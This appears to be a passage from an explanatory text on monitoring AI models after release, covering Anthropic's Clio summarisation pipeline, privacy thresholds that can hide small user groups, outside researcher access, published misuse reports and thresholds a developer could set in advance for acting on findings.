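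A field test of the homework tutor would need to give pupils more freedom in how they use it. Suppose its maker lends the tutor to 600 pupils for six weeks, and 2 percent of them, or twelve pupils, begin to confide in it. That is enough to reveal the use, but too few to show whether the tutor makes pupils talk less to adults. Some pupils will also keep their troubles to themselves if they know that researchers may read the conversations, so a field test can miss a private use even when the right people take part.

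### Monitoring use with Clio

Once a model is out, a hosted service gives its developer a record of what people actually do. Nobody could read millions of conversations, and users would not want strangers to try. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic uses its own models to summarise them. The method works as follows:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation in a sample and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
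2. Software converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model gives each remaining cluster a title and a short description. Another check removes descriptions that still contain private information.
5. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad categories to narrow ones, and analysts can see how large each one is and how fast it is growing.

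Clio can find uses that nobody listed beforehand. Among thousands of clusters, Anthropic found people asking Claude to interpret dreams and to run fantasy role-playing games. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to discuss elder care. Clio also exposed a network of automated accounts that used the free service to write search-engine spam. The network could be detected only from the pattern across accounts, not from any single conversation, and Anthropic banned the accounts.

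In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94 percent in the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Real conversations are less focused than invented ones, so its accuracy in practice may be lower.

The questions analysts ask also affect the results. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one in each, however trivial. The resulting clusters exaggerate how often things go wrong. An analyst can avoid this by allowing the answer "nothing notable".

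### How a privacy threshold can hide a small group

Clio drops small clusters to protect people's privacy. A cluster about the members of one local congregation, for example, could reveal something sensitive about them even if it named nobody. But a group that has just begun to use a model in a new way is also small, so the same rule can hide it.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's summaries, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of a cluster that Clio would remove. Suppose a chat service handles 20 million conversations in a month, and lonely teenagers account for 2,400 of them, or 0.012 percent. A random sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 30 of theirs:

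250,000 × 0.00012 = 30

Even if Clio put all 30 in one cluster, it would drop that cluster. A sample of one million would contain about 120, enough for Clio to keep the cluster. Tamkin and colleagues reported a cost of roughly $49 per 100,000 conversations, so the larger sample would cost about $490, a trivial amount for a developer.

Even with a larger sample, the cluster could be removed for having too few accounts if a dozen heavy users wrote all 120 conversations. The conversations may also end up in different clusters. A pupil who asks about algebra and then talks about her parents might be grouped with the many users who wanted ordinary help with homework. Analysts could find her by asking whether the user mentions a personal worry, but they would already need to suspect that some pupils do.

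Developers could reduce the problem by publishing the share of conversations in the clusters they drop. If that share rose from 3 to 5 percent in a month, outsiders would know that something had changed, though they wouldn't know what. A few staff could then examine smaller clusters under stricter rules than those for publication.

### Access for outside researchers

Normally only the developer can run such an analysis. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that companies have a competitive reason to keep usage data private, since rivals could learn about a company's customers from it.

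In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and METR, choose their own questions for the system, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Anthropic ran each study on about 250,000 conversations from April and May and gave the researchers descriptions and totals, but not the conversations themselves. The researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company, but it could remove results to protect privacy, its secrets or its safeguards, and it removed or redacted between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of each group's clusters.

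This is an improvement, although Anthropic still chose the partners, drew the samples and reviewed the results. The studies also left out business customers and companies that build products on Claude, such as the maker of a homework tutor.

Anthropic also asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results. They could not identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular piece of open-source software. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster "substantially". That will protect people better but hide more small groups unless the samples grow too.

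### Incident reports and published statistics

Anyone harmed by the use of a model can report the harm, including people who don't appear in the developer's records of its users. Spammers used an OpenAI model to write a different message for each target, so that filters would not recognise the messages, and reached 80,000 websites. OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* reports that this went unnoticed for four months, until the security company SentinelOne told OpenAI. OpenAI had the account's records throughout, but outsiders recognised the scheme first by examining the spam.

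Developers can also publish the cases they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who often targeted American men in their forties with medical jobs by replying to their social media posts about golf. An evaluator would have been very unlikely to name that group before release. The men could be harmed by this use of ChatGPT without using it themselves. Now that OpenAI has described the method, doctors' associations could warn their members.

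Each developer sees only part of such a scheme if the people behind it use models from several companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions a probably Russian propaganda operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video generator. The two companies would have to share information to find out what the operation produced.

Case reports are hard to interpret without usage statistics, which is a good reason to require developers to publish them. In 2022 OpenAI was considering whether to publish statistics on safety incidents too. If every large developer had to report the same categories each quarter, none would be at a disadvantage from disclosing more than its rivals, and researchers could compare companies. The categories would need regular revision, because every new use would fall under "other" in a fixed list.

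### The price of waiting for evidence

Monitoring, like the surveillance of approved drugs, finds harm only after someone has been exposed to it. Releasing a model in stages limits how many people are exposed. Suppose a harm affects one user in 1,000. A first stage with 10,000 users would produce about ten cases, perhaps enough for the developer to notice, whereas a release to 700 million people would produce about 700,000. But if the harm affects one user in 100,000, there is a 90 percent chance that the first stage produces no cases, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

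Whether a limited release is an acceptable way to learn about a harm depends on how serious the harm is. A closely watched trial seems a reasonable way to find out whether an AI tutor sometimes gives lonely pupils clumsy advice, and it may be the only way. It would be reckless to wait for the first user who makes a biological weapon, so developers should test whether a model can help make one before the first stage of release.

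Early users can also be a misleading guide to later ones, who may differ from them, as happened with ChatGPT. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or even years, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. The research can still reveal a group of users, who will probably move to the new model.

Neither staged release nor monitoring works well for open-weight models. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. From then on, the company could not monitor or stop everyone who used the model. Developers of open-weight models have to rely on field tests before release, and on surveys, incident reports and public forums afterwards, much as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

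### What a developer has to decide in advance

A developer can collect all this evidence and still not act on it. For monitoring to change anything, the developer has to decide beforehand what to measure, what result will require action, and who has the authority to act.

According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, OpenAI's system flags conversations in which someone seems to be planning to harm others. A human reviewer then decides whether the threat is imminent, and can report the person to the police. This procedure suits dangers that are visible in a single conversation, but detecting gradual changes in how thousands of people live requires measuring the whole group.

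For the homework tutor, the measure could be the share of conversations in which a pupil raises a personal worry and the tutor never suggests talking to an adult. The company might decide that if this share exceeds one in 500 for three weeks in a row, its head of child safety must, within seven days, either change the tutor or switch it off at night, without asking the sales department. The rule would require three weeks because misbehaviour rates fluctuate, and an alarm after every bad week would be false so often that staff would learn to ignore it.

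The best time to set the threshold is before release, when nobody yet depends on the product's income. After release, a company can easily find a reason why the latest figure is not bad enough to act on. If the company also publishes the threshold, outsiders who can see the measurements can check whether it kept to it.

A company cannot write a measure for a use that nobody has imagined, but it can commit to looking for new uses regularly. Each month, someone outside the product team could review the fastest-growing clusters of conversations and a random selection of conversations that fit no cluster well, with names and other private details removed. The reviewer would record which new groups had appeared and what the company would do about each. If the company decided to do nothing, the reviewer would have to record the reason and a date for looking again.
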